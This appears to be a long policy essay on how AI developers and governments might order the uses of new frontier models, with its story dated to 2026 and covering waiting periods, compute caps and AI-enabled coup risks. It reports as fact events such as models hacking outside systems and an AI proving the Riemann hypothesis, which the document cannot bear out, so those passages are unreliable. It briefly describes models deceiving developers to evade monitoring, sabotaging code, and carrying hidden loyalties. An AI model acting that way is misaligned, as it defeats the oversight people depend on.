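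In practice, nobody knows *a* beforehand. Suppose it is equally likely to be 30% or zero. A developer that had to commit in advance would do best to build tools for about 1.7 months, for an expected output of 10.4. If it could tell after one month whether the tools were working, it could stop if they weren't and continue to 3.3 months if they were, which would raise the expected output to about 11.2. This favours an early trial over a fixed tools-first phase, especially for forecasting tools, whose value depends on whether anyone in charge uses them.

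The philosopher Toby Ord made a broader version of the tools-first argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People see distant problems poorly, so early work may address the wrong danger or prove unnecessary because someone else would have done it. Ord calls this nearsightedness, which favours doing direct work later. Early effort is better spent on correcting a wrong course, gaining lasting skills or influence, and recruiting others. He thought it plausible that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

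Ord was considering timescales of decades. Over a few months, a developer can see its problems more clearly, and recruits have less time to contribute enough to justify the effort of finding them. But another of his considerations, serial depth, becomes more important. It applies to work whose stages people have to finish one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about this factor and noted that business examples involved a couple of years at most. A couple of years is short compared with decades, but very long when new models arrive every few months.

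### Why splitting usually beats taking turns

Doubling the chips on a project rarely doubles its speed. In Gan's scenario, a developer has to quadruple the computing power for capability research to make it twice as fast. If other uses behave similarly, a developer that moves all its chips from one project to the next gets less done than one that splits them among several projects at once.

Suppose two projects share 100 units of computing power, and each project's monthly progress is the square root of the units it receives. If they take turns, each using all 100 units for one month, each makes √100 = 10 units of progress. If each gets 50 units for both months, each makes 2 × √50, or about 14. But after one month, the first project has made only about 7 units of progress instead of 10. Taking turns is therefore better only if that early difference matters, for example because attackers will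 have a new model by then.

The shares need not be equal. If progress on one project is worth twice as much as progress on the other, the best split is 80 to 20. If it is worth three times as much, the split becomes 90 to 10, so the other project still gets a share even when one is clearly better.

A developer that gives safety research more chips must take them from another use, and Gan compares taking them from customers with taking them from capability research. Each further cut hurts customers more, because they give up increasingly valuable uses. A small safety programme can therefore draw on customers alone, but a large one should usually draw on capability research too. The same cut also delays capability research less when its share of computing power is larger. In Gan's baseline, once that share exceeds about 64%, taking chips from capability research does less harm than taking them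 from customers. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Diminishing returns also affect timing. In a reply to Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for more direct work early on, because nobody knows when a danger will arrive. If it arrives soon, people will have done little work on it, so each extra hour helps more. In a simplified form:

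*value of extra work = chance of facing the problem × relevance of today's work ÷ total work the problem will receive*

Cotton-Barratt compared human-level AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later. His colleagues' median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely and would receive a tenth as much work, but that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it. Since 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, extra work on the later scenario was worth about 1.5 times as much. The colleagues' estimates varied so much that using a different person's could reverse the result, and Cotton-Barratt favoured a portfolio of efforts aimed at both scenarios.

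Later work supports this view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that donors should probably spend more now. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape people's whole portfolio of work.

Rapid growth in AI labour strengthens the case for dealing with early dangers. In the earlier example, where this labour doubles every six months, a danger due in three months can receive only about 1/150 as much work as one due in three years. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, an extra hour of equally relevant work now would be worth the same on either danger if the early one were 150 times less likely. Forethought similarly argues that only people working before an early change can prepare for it, while AI labour may far exceed their work on later changes.

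That ratio is too extreme to follow literally, because a small effort may have no chance of stopping a danger due so soon. It also doesn't apply to slow physical work. For example, if nobody had started installing air filters in 2027, a million AI copies in 2029 could not make up for the delay.

### Medicine and growth first

All four candidates reduce risks, and IFP objects that a strategy focused only on the risks of new technology neglects the people progress could save. Each month of delay to the medical technologies on Trefethen's list results in about 300,000 deaths. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, but if that time is fixed, starting a month earlier still delivers the drug a month earlier.

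As with vaccines, the main limit is how many candidate treatments people can test. Amodei expects AI to overload drug regulators unless they reform, for example by accepting reliable simulations in place of some animal tests. Work on medicine should therefore start early, but it doesn't need most of the chips.

The case for giving economic growth special priority is weaker, because paying customers already support it. Carlsmith accepts that a richer and healthier society might handle AI better, but considers the effect too diffuse for people working on safety to focus on.

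Bostrom makes a far more ambitious argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with superintelligence. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

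If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The calculation includes only people alive today, and Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for other work. Anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept far less risk.

Even on Bostrom's terms, safety research can be worth waiting for. In his model, with an initial risk of 20%, it is best to launch immediately if safety work reduces the risk by 1% a year, to wait eight months if it reduces the risk by 10% a year, and to wait 2.6 years if the reduction is 50% a year. In many cases he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The argument from lives lost therefore supports fast capability research at first, and then a period when safety has priority.

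### Capability research first, to keep a lead

A developer that falls behind may have little say over how the most powerful models are used. IFP makes this argument about countries, citing China's AI-enabled mass surveillance and saying that no other strong democracy is ready to take over if the United States loses its lead. A lead also gives a developer time for safety research. With a six-month lead, it can spend three months on that research and stay in front, which is impossible with a one-month lead.

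But this argument will be just as strong next month if the rival is still close, so a developer that always follows it will never reach the other uses. IFP itself says that export controls cannot preserve the American advantage forever, and that the country should use the time they provide to steer AI in a better direction.

There are also ways to protect a lead without giving capability research all the chips. Better security makes models harder to steal, and export controls limit rivals' computing power. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, which would give them time for safety work without any of them losing its commercial position. Putting capability research first is most defensible when the lead is very short, the rival is much less careful and no agreement is possible. Even then, the developer should decide beforehand how large a lead would be enough.

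### No advanced systems until people understand alignment better

The argument that people must make radical progress on alignment before using AI for safety research could also apply to the other candidates. Cyber defence can give a system access to hospital networks, pandemic research can give it knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and advisory tools can give it influence over ministers. A hostile system could behave well in any of these jobs until it had enough access to do serious harm, so changing the order would not solve the problem.

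For work that depends mainly on people, waiting would do less harm than it seems. Weaker public models already help companies repair their own code, and many pandemic defences need no frontier model at all. A developer could leave this work to older models with longer track records while it studied the new one.

Safety research would lose more, because researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument supports studying a new system before relying on it, but not refusing to run it.

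### When people and institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, a developer can choose which work to start first but can't control the order in which the benefits arrive. It could start on vaccines before software repairs, and the repairs could still reach people years earlier.

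Kapoor and colleagues think these obstacles can be changed. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they think the next step is to ask how to test drugs faster. A planned order should ask how to reduce the obstacles to every use, and account for the people who will check, approve and install the results. If a health ministry can't review new treatments until spring, more AI-designed treatments in January won't help, but AI that prepares the trials might.

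Their view also suggests that if nobody plans an order, capability research would probably show results before protective uses, even with equal shares of AI labour. A developer can adopt its own improvements to AI research quickly, whereas most protective uses depend on thousands of other organisations. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, and this limit would slow capability research. But they take recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, seriously enough to measure progress towards it.

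They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so one developer can't protect everyone by carefully choosing which uses come first. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they call society's resilience the most neglected. Much of the work on resilience can begin before the next model arrives, and a ministry or hospital that waits for the model will still have to hire staff, change its procedures and learn to use the results.

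## Who decides the order now?

So far, nobody has chosen an overall order. The main uses since 2022 overlapped, and each had a different sponsor with different reasons.

| Use | Who chose it | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | OpenAI, then its rivals | Users, subscriptions and evidence of what people want from AI |
| Programming | Developers and business customers | Revenue, and a tool that also speeds up the developers' own work |
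| AI research inside the companies | Executives and research leaders | Faster progress towards the next model |
| Military targeting | The US military and its suppliers | Faster selection of targets, and government contracts |
| Finding software flaws for selected defenders | Anthropic, later with the US government | Early repairs for the partners, and more time before a public release |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, and its popularity drew other companies into the same market. Programming turned out to bring in more money per user. In June 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, exercised an option to buy the maker of the programming tool Cursor for $60 billion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

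Developers keep some AI research for themselves. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 guardrails that stop it from helping customers with work relevant to building frontier language models, while the company's staff kept using Claude for AI research. Anthropic said it was worried about accelerating development, but critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The company had also planned to hide from users when the guardrails diverted their requests to a weaker model, but dropped the plan after protests.

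Armed forces were using AI to analyse images years before ChatGPT. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported. By June, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had introduced for defence, to conduct cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Center for AI Safety.

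Cyber defence is the only one of the four candidates for which a developer has withheld its best model from everyone else. Some of the strongest models have meanwhile been used for pure mathematics. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. A famous proof tests a model's reasoning and advertises its developer, though hardly anyone would put number theory first to reduce risk.

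### How a developer decides

Executives divide chips and staff among teams and can change the division quickly. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company could not sell the model to the public without those safeguards, so the work had a commercial deadline. No launch depends on research into a danger two models away, so its supporters inside the company have a weaker case for more chips.

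A new model usually goes to the developer's own staff first, then to selected partners and finally to the public. At first, the developer decides every use. Later, customers decide many of the uses, although the developer still sets the price and the limits.

Investors want the revenue that comes with the later stages. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even a 5% annual return on $2 trillion would require the company to add $100 billion of value a year.

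OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might give its managers more freedom, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will want a return too. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

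By November the dispute had moved to whether the newest models should be released at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

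These sources are anonymous, so their accounts show that the disagreement is serious but not how many employees hold each view. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

If a developer kept its model for internal use only, it would have much more control over the order, because outsiders could no longer rent the model for their own work. Some people suggest that companies could sell products for science or business without giving customers the model itself. Customers would then still have some influence, but only over the kinds of work the company had agreed to sell. The developer could also keep using the model to build its successor.

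### What the US government asked for, and what it ordered

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly binds government agencies. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The cybersecurity agency CISA had the same deadline to issue directives that would, among other things, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The US government has therefore made one protective use of AI, cybersecurity, an early priority, at least on paper.

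The executive order is voluntary for developers. They may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier outline had suggested 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also bars using its provisions to create mandatory licensing.

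Two limits matter for the choice of first uses. First, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered based on their cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous only in biology might not count. Second, the 30 days come before a planned release to partners, and a developer that keeps a model for its own research plans no such release, however powerful the model is.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Unlike the executive order, the directive was compulsory, and it covered use of the models inside the company.

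The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the shutdown took very little away from attackers, while vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

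A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Center for AI Safety also saw a case for intervening, because Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, and the public version might be dangerous too if people could easily bypass them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work.

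The government then decided who would get the models back first. It approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Many other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week. Altman had planned to open it to everyone, but at the government's request OpenAI began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

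The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Fable directive was an implicit threat to every other developer. It seems to have had that effect, even if it was not legally a threat, because a company that has just watched the government shut down a rival's main product will find it hard to treat the next request as optional.

In early August, officials presented the voluntary framework that the June order had required them to design. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, but the administration did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out downloadable models. During the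 review, the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model. That would restrict internal deployment, but the companies were told to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, so staff might already have used them for months.

On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

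- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". A company could meet all four commitments and still devote nearly all its AI labour to capability research, because the commitments cover how it controls its models, not what the models work on.

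Talks with China have produced even less that anyone could enforce. Axios reported in September that the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that promise.

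### Employees ask for a brake

Employees of the leading companies had asked for something more ambitious in July. Pacing the Frontier (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatories, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, argue that competitive pressure is too strong for any company or country to slow down alone.

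The letter is good evidence that some of the people closest to these decisions don't feel free to make them as they would like. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The letter doesn't call for an immediate pause or propose what AI should work on in the meantime.

### Who should decide?

Developers have the best information because they are the first to see what a model can do. They can also redirect it quickly and refuse a dangerous customer. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* describes a long dispute in which Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and broad domestic surveillance. The Pentagon answered that a private company's rules should not constrain military policy.

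Both sides have a point. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's chief executive, so it is odd for that executive to decide how a democracy fights. But if a government wanted to spy on its own citizens, a supplier's refusal could be a valuable obstacle, though one that is easy to get around because the government can turn to another supplier. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic over its own contract.

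Developers should also not be left to make the choice because they have weak incentives to prevent harm to others. OpenAI accepts in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", although a large company may also prefer rules that small competitors would struggle to follow. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would flock to models that looked government-approved.

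A national government can bind all the developers in its territory, so none of them loses customers to a less careful domestic competitor. It can also pay for uses that have no market. But officials have interests of their own. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules an administration could give its own party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the opposition. It has no evidence that this has happened, but the public would be unlikely to find out if it did. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

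Some critics of the administration still want the government to have more formal power. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. Amodei and Anthropic want the government to be able to block deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe and to impose fines tied to a company's global revenue. Their rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

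These proposals would let a government stop a bad use, which requires much less knowledge than ranking the good ones. An official can reasonably conclude that nobody should release a model that helps people make pathogens, without knowing whether vaccines or software repairs should get the next thousand chips.

An international body could in principle bind both American and Chinese developers, so neither country would have to fall behind to be careful. The July letter supports an international effort for this reason. But no existing body has this authority, and the two leading countries would have to grant it. Anyone who captured a body that directed the work of every advanced AI would also gain enormous power. An agreement to forbid a few uses is easier to imagine and less dangerous than a world committee that allocates chips.

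The public could decide through legislatures, which debate in the open and answer to voters. Members of Congress drafted several bills in 2026. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines a "critical safety incident" to include the theft of a model, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its decisions. But a bill can take a year or more to pass, and by then developers may have released several new models.

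Citizens' assemblies are another possibility. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time with experts and ask for recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered abortion in 2016 and 2017, and its work led to a referendum that changed the constitution in 2018. An assembly on AI could sensibly discuss how much delay to new medicines people would accept for more safety research, or which uses no company should begin without public consent. It would be too slow to decide how to divide a data centre's computing capacity from week to week, and its advice would change nothing unless a legislature or developer had promised to act on it.

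In a workable division of labour, legislators would forbid some first uses and fund others, an agency would enforce those decisions, and developers would choose within the limits. Developers, who have the most information, would make the quick decisions, but they would not decide what risks everyone else must take.

### Could the first user seize power?

Whoever directs the first transformative AI might use it to take control of a country. Coup plotters have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work.

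A simple calculation shows why refusal matters. If a plot needs 20 people, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is:

*0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%*

If a plot needs 20 people and each has an 80% chance of going along, the chance that all of them do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of them, the plot needs only five people, and the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real people influence each other, so their choices are not independent. Copies of one model are even less independent, so a thousand copies trained to obey the same leader provide no more protection than one.

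Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly build an AI workforce loyal to them personally. A few insiders could secretly train a model to serve them but behave normally until it had spread through the government or army. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. This last danger is greatest during internal deployment, especially if the developer has used the first months of that deployment to pull further ahead.

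There are good reasons to doubt that a company could seize power with today's AI systems. Software cannot physically occupy a parliament, armies still consist mainly of people, and a developer whose rivals are only a few months behind would face opponents with similar tools. These reasons become weaker as armed forces automate, or if companies keep much stronger models to themselves for long periods. A government leader needs less from AI than a company executive does, because the leader already has an army and legal authority.

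Employees are one existing check. The people who spoke to Mills, and the 1,171 who signed the July letter, could embarrass their employers because the companies still need them. If AI does nearly all the research, a company could lose its most worried employees without losing much of its output.

Forethought proposes safeguards meant to replace the human refusals that automation removes. Developers would train models not to help anyone, including the company's own executives, seize power illegally. In the example above, a model with a 90% chance of refusing would cut the plot's chance of success from 33% to about 3%. But the person who controls the training can remove the refusal, so independent experts would have to check models for hidden loyalties. A developer could also require several people to approve any very large or sensitive use of AI labour, and keep records that no single executive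 could alter.

Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that nobody could control an entire army through a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems. Forethought also wants developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, so that courts and legislatures, for example, do not have much weaker tools than the executive they supervise. Such sharing conflicts with restricting a dangerous model to very few users. A partial answer is to give the overseers enough access to investigate misuse without giving them the most dangerous hacking or biological abilities.

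These safeguards are one of the few cases where a strict order makes sense. Governments and developers should put them in place before they hand AI control of weapons, police systems or the training of its successors, because a leader who has already used AI to take power can switch them off.

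## What would a rule that puts safety uses first achieve?

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a rule that Anthropic adopted on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. During those days, it may use the model for alignment and security work after internal approval.

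The rule bars one use of the new model but doesn't require any other. Anthropic could obey it by leaving the model idle for two weeks, and its capability researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Anthropic announced several other measures on the same day. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the six-week delay to pretraining was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

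Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were moving, including some of the most senior. These moves may help safety research more than the waiting period, because people who can check results are scarcer than AI copies that can produce them. But Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them.

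### The legal version

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the waiting period as one of five principles for a law covering frontier developers. The period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. For years, developers have used AI to filter training data and to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient. At the other extreme, a model might build its own successor with no human intervention or understanding, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow that. Banning all AI help with AI development would stop the ordinary work too. A waiting period lets that work continue with older models but limits how quickly each new model can contribute to the next.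 Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

He does not want to stop development altogether. He thinks that stopping would be infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that people can build it safely if they slow down enough.

Anthropic's own period is much shorter than the one it wants the law to require. Häggström says this is because Amodei won't adopt the longer one without guarantees that competitors will do the same. A law would mostly solve that problem among American companies, but not between American and Chinese ones.

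### How 14 days becomes a week

Suppose the next model needs 180 days of research at the old model's pace, and the new model doubles that pace. Without a waiting period, the next model is ready in 90 days. With a 14-day wait, researchers do 14 days of work at the old pace and the remaining 166 days' worth in 83 days, for a total of 97. The wait has cost them seven days, half its length, because they kept working throughout. In general:

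*delay per model = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)*

A 14-day wait sets research back by little more than one day if the new model speeds up research by only 10%, but by almost 13 days if the speedup is tenfold.

The wait gives safety researchers more time with the new model before the next one arrives. It doesn't give them a better tool, because they would have had the same model without the wait. If the new model also doubles their pace, the example works out as follows.

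| Waiting period | Delay per model | Delay over six models | Extra safety research before each next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 42 days | 8% |
| 60 days | 30 days | 180 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 270 days | 50% |

The last column assumes that safety researchers can make good use of the time, which depends on how fast people can check the results. Two weeks is long enough for the kind of work AI already does well. For example, nine copies of Claude at Anthropic needed five days for their experiment on weak-to-strong supervision.

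Researchers also get to examine the new model before it helps to build its successor. If they find on the tenth day that it sabotages code, it has not yet had a chance to sabotage the next model. But 14 days may be too short to find the most worrying behaviour. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that some problems are hard to find in brief tests, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when a model works on a long task. It proposes a similar rule that would bar all internal uses except safety testing for a period that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

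### The modelled delays

Two groups have estimated how much a waiting period would slow AI down.

| Estimate | What it measures | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Time until AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI Futures Project | Time until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
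| Gould and Bostock | Time until superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The first two rows come from Lifland, and the third comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The figures differ largely because they measure the delay to different events. Each wait postpones every later model, so the delay grows with each generation and is longest for superintelligence, which comes last.

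The delays are still modest, because researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its wait. Gould and Bostock point out that this model is only slightly behind the new one. But the delays would exceed the two or three days expected from the pretraining delay, as long as Anthropic applies the rule to every new model throughout the period of rapid progress.

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result does not independently confirm the project's figures. Both would be wrong if that model were wrong. Lifland also describes the project's figures as highly uncertain medians.

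The project's estimate for the longer wait also rests on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's law would cover only significant improvements, so a developer could release a series of upgrades to its own researchers, each too small to trigger a wait. annawang's proposal deals with this by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small upgrades eventually add up to a significant one.

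The start date matters too. Developers save many versions of a model during training. If the 14 days started with an early version, they could end before training finished.

### If progress is slower

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much the forecasts depend on a single assumption. That analysis adapts the AI Futures Project's model and separates two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up at full scale. The other is judging whether a better test score reflects anything of real value. AI can practise the first because it gets quick feedback, but the second is hard to measure. If AI improves at both equally fast, it can automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, that date moves to February 2029.

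This 20-month change is four times the longest delay the AI Futures Project expects from a 90-day wait. Forecasters' disagreement about the pace of progress is therefore much larger than the effect of the rules they are evaluating.

Some people expect even slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

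A 14-day waiting period slows research very little when progress is gradual, and much more when progress is fast enough to be dangerous. This makes it useful when nobody knows who is right about how fast progress will be. Suppose better models double the pace of research every six months. Researchers using a model that is two weeks out of date would then work about 5% more slowly than they could with the newest one. If the pace doubled every month, they would work more than 25% more slowly.

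### Capping the chips instead

A government could instead limit the share of computing power that a developer spends on capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Larsen and Dean call this estimate rough.

Their example is a developer that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, which includes safety. If a cap reduces capability research to 19%, the share for serving customers can rise to 51% and the share for other research to 11%. A cap therefore changes how the developer divides its AI labour, while a waiting period may not.

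A cap may also have more effect because research needs experiments as well as ideas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out the extra computing power the company would have bought as its researchers became more productive. Including it brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a simple formula for the pace of progress:

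*pace of progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power⁰·⁴⁵*

By this formula, cutting research's share of a developer's chips from 64% to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its former pace, even if research labour stayed the same. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the cap would probably reduce labour too and slow progress further.

But unlike a waiting period, a percentage cap becomes less restrictive as the developer buys more chips. ronbodkin's model assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, after about 17 months, 15% of the developer's chips would provide as much computing power as it originally had for research.

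In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-lasting benefits. They think the two are close enough in value that if one is clearly more feasible, people should push for that one.

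Both rules also require someone to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This definition would stop a developer from relabelling its capability research as safety work, but it could also penalise some valuable alignment research, such as work on how models learn from flawed teaching.

Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers to block the training or use of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. CyberScoop reports that he prefers this because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. Under a cap on computing power, a developer can't get more research time by making its models safer. But blocking a model depends on judging how dangerous it is, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring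 risk is so immature.

A third possibility is to require safety research directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that a rule could require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else.

Gan's model gives some support to a milder version. In it, a developer that moves chips from customers to safety research early, without delaying any capability, brings the chance of catastrophe within one percentage point of the level reached by the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. When the initial chance is 25%, moving the chips reduces it to 14%. If the model is even roughly right, a rule that only delays capability research misses a large benefit that reserving a minimum share of chips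 for safety research would provide.

### Only models the public can use

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a different test, under which developers could use a model in their own AI research only after releasing it publicly. People outside the company could then see how capable the models used in research had become, and rivals would have less reason to race against abilities they could only guess at. Developers could still earn money from their best models. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow progress enough on its own.

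From late February to late September 2026, the best model available to most Anthropic employees was about five points ahead of the company's best public model on a capability index. The gap would have been 4.5 points if the company had not had to withdraw Fable 5 for part of that time. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic's researchers would not have had that advantage.
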